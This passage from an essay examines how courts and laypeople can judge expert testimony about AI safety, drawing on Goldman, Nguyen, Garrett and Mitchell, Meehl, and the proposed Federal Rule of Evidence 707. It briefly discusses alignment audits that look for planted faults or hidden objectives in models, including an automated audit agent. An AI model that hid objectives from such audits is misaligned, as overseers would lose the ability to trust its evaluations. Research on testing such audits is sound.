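Goldman is wary of judging a claim by how many experts agree with it. Suppose an expert would call a safe system safe 80 per cent of the time and a dangerous one safe 30 per cent of the time. The expert's approval then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by about 2.7. A second, equally good expert who independently reaches the same verdict raises that multiplier to about 7. Adding followers who repeat whatever the first expert says leaves it at 2.7, however many there are. A long list of signatures on a statement about AI is therefore strong evidence only to the extent that the signatories reached their judgments independently.

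Degrees and honours are only as good as the awarders' ability to recognise skill. Interests are easier for an outsider to see. In the OpenAI trial, Musk ran a competitor and stood to gain from testimony about reckless companies, while OpenAI stood to gain from its exclusion. But Russell had given the same warnings for years before the lawsuit, so Musk cannot have bought them. The 1995 Bendectin ruling gave the most weight to this kind of independence, but Gonzalez Rogers did not mention it.

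Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence a layperson can get. In his example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse. Few people could work out the date themselves, but anyone can check the prediction by looking up on the day. A layperson can likewise check the red-teamer's claims within seconds and the auditor's in auditing games, but may never be able to check the strategist's.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

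The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen considers what happens when laypeople can't check experts' claims against an observable event such as an eclipse. In "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers", Nguyen describes fields in which a person needs expertise to tell who the experts are. Such a field, which Nguyen calls a cognitive island, has no test that an outsider could apply and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen is mainly interested in morality and art, where people with poor judgment tend to find poor advisers convincing.

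This error can compound. Suppose a funder slightly overrates dramatic stories about AI. The funder picks an adviser who tells them well, learns from that adviser to value drama more, and then uses that altered judgment to choose the next adviser. Each adviser agrees with the last, which the funder takes as confirmation. A funder who began with a bias towards reassurance would drift just as far in the other direction. Nguyen notes that people on an island can still look for inconsistency and compare several advisers, but these checks are much weaker than seeing whether a predicted eclipse occurs.

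Outsiders can test alignment's claims about training methods and planted faults, but they mostly can't test its conceptual research. People disagree about whether that research has a usable link to the testable parts. One could argue that a strategist who predicts experiments well understands AI in a way that should improve the strategy too. Fractionated expertise is a reason for caution, and so is the extinction tournament, where accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with people's long-term estimates. The link would be more convincing if the strategist could point to specific steps in the plan that depend on the same knowledge as the experiments.

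### Demanding proof of proficiency

In "The Proficiency of Experts" (2018), the law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell argue that courts should stop treating an expert's career as proof of skill. They write that judges who qualify an expert assume the person can do something better than a layperson, but almost never ask for evidence of it. They collected two decades of proficiency tests of fingerprint examiners and found surprisingly high rates of false matches, though the profession had described itself as nearly infallible. Judges had often refused to let the opposing side see or use such results.

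Garrett and Mitchell argue that anyone whose opinions could turn out false can be tested. They would require proof of proficiency from "black-box" experts, who reach conclusions through subjective judgment that nobody else can retrace. For other experts, they say judges should use any existing test results to decide who qualifies, and juries should hear those results.

For an alignment auditor, such a test might consist of 20 models, 10 of them clean, with a pass mark of 15 correct verdicts. Someone who guessed would pass about 2 per cent of the time, while an auditor whose verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time would fail about 20 per cent of the time. Using more models would reduce both error rates but cost more.

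Some object that the tests can be too easy or measure the wrong skill. Commercial pressure may have made some firearms tests too easy, and a test might involve spotting planted faults when the case concerns a natural one. These are reasons to have independent organisers and realistic cases, but not to go back to credentials. Credentials have the same faults to a greater degree, because a doctorate rarely tests the skill at issue.

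A harder objection is that the demand for testing might exclude people whom a court needs to hear. If a new danger appears, the first researchers to understand it will have no test to take. A wealthy company could pay for its experts to be tested while an injured person's experts went untested. A strict rule might also have kept Russell from testifying, since no test exists for opinions about the incentives of the AI industry.

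Garrett and Mitchell's focus on black-box experts answers part of this. An expert who shows each step does not ask the jury to trust an unexamined judgment, so Russell could have supported his third opinion with the investment figures alone. A red-teamer who demonstrates an attack needs no certificate either. The demand for testing would apply mainly to people who say "I have looked at this model and it seems safe to me". It is reasonable to ask them for test results, because they could take a test and the listener has nothing else to check. A strategist of superintelligence who asks for the same trust could not take such a test, so a court that followed the proposal would have to reject the testimony.

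### Machines have no careers

Courts have begun to consider machines as experts, although machines have no career experience. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which simple statistical formulas almost always predicted outcomes more accurately than clinicians. A later review of 136 studies, cited by Kahneman and Klein, found formulas better in 63, people better in 8 and no real difference in 65. Formulas have an advantage when the available cues are only weakly predictive, because they apply the same weights every time. A court that preferred human experience to a machine's output on principle would therefore often choose the less accurate source.

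If an expert witness relies on an AI program, Rule 702 applies to the expert. But a party can also present the program's output through somebody who merely "pressed the button" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). For example, an officer might show a jury the result of a facial recognition search without knowing how the program works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies in that case, and nobody can cross-examine the program.

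The advisory committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the first version, which applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The output had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have covered the same statement from a human witness. The output of basic scientific instruments was exempt.

According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish this draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Public comment closed in February 2026. Some commenters saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already receiving such evidence, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal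 Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether a human expert should always have to explain the program.

The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. Furman includes a draft note describing such proof as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Judges would ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether its training data represented the people involved, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had tested it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable,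 unless an expert can describe the training and show that the process rarely errs.

These questions could also be asked of an automated alignment audit. Suppose a company's employee ran an AI agent to audit a model, then presented a jury with the agent's report that the model had no hidden objective. The judge would have to ask how well the agent does on similar models, because the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded far more often with some kinds of planted fault than with others. A detection rate would not be much use without evidence about which kind of test model the company's model resembled.

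The draft rule would demand more of a machine than Gonzalez Rogers demanded of Russell. One reason is that lawyers can cross-examine a person, as OpenAI's lawyers did to show the limits of what Russell had studied. But cross-examination doesn't produce an error rate, and it works badly on skilled people who don't know how they reach their judgments, like the nurses who detected infections. The draft's approach to unexplained AI output would also work for such a nurse, because a judge could accept a judgment that nobody can explain if tests show that it is usually right. A judge could already ask a human auditor of AI models for the same kind of test results, without a new rule.

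On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft of Rule 707 for comment and to consult technology experts first, at its fall meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. In late August LexVisio described the rule as still under review. In the meantime, judges have to decide case by case what to require of an AI system's opinion when no expert vouches for it.
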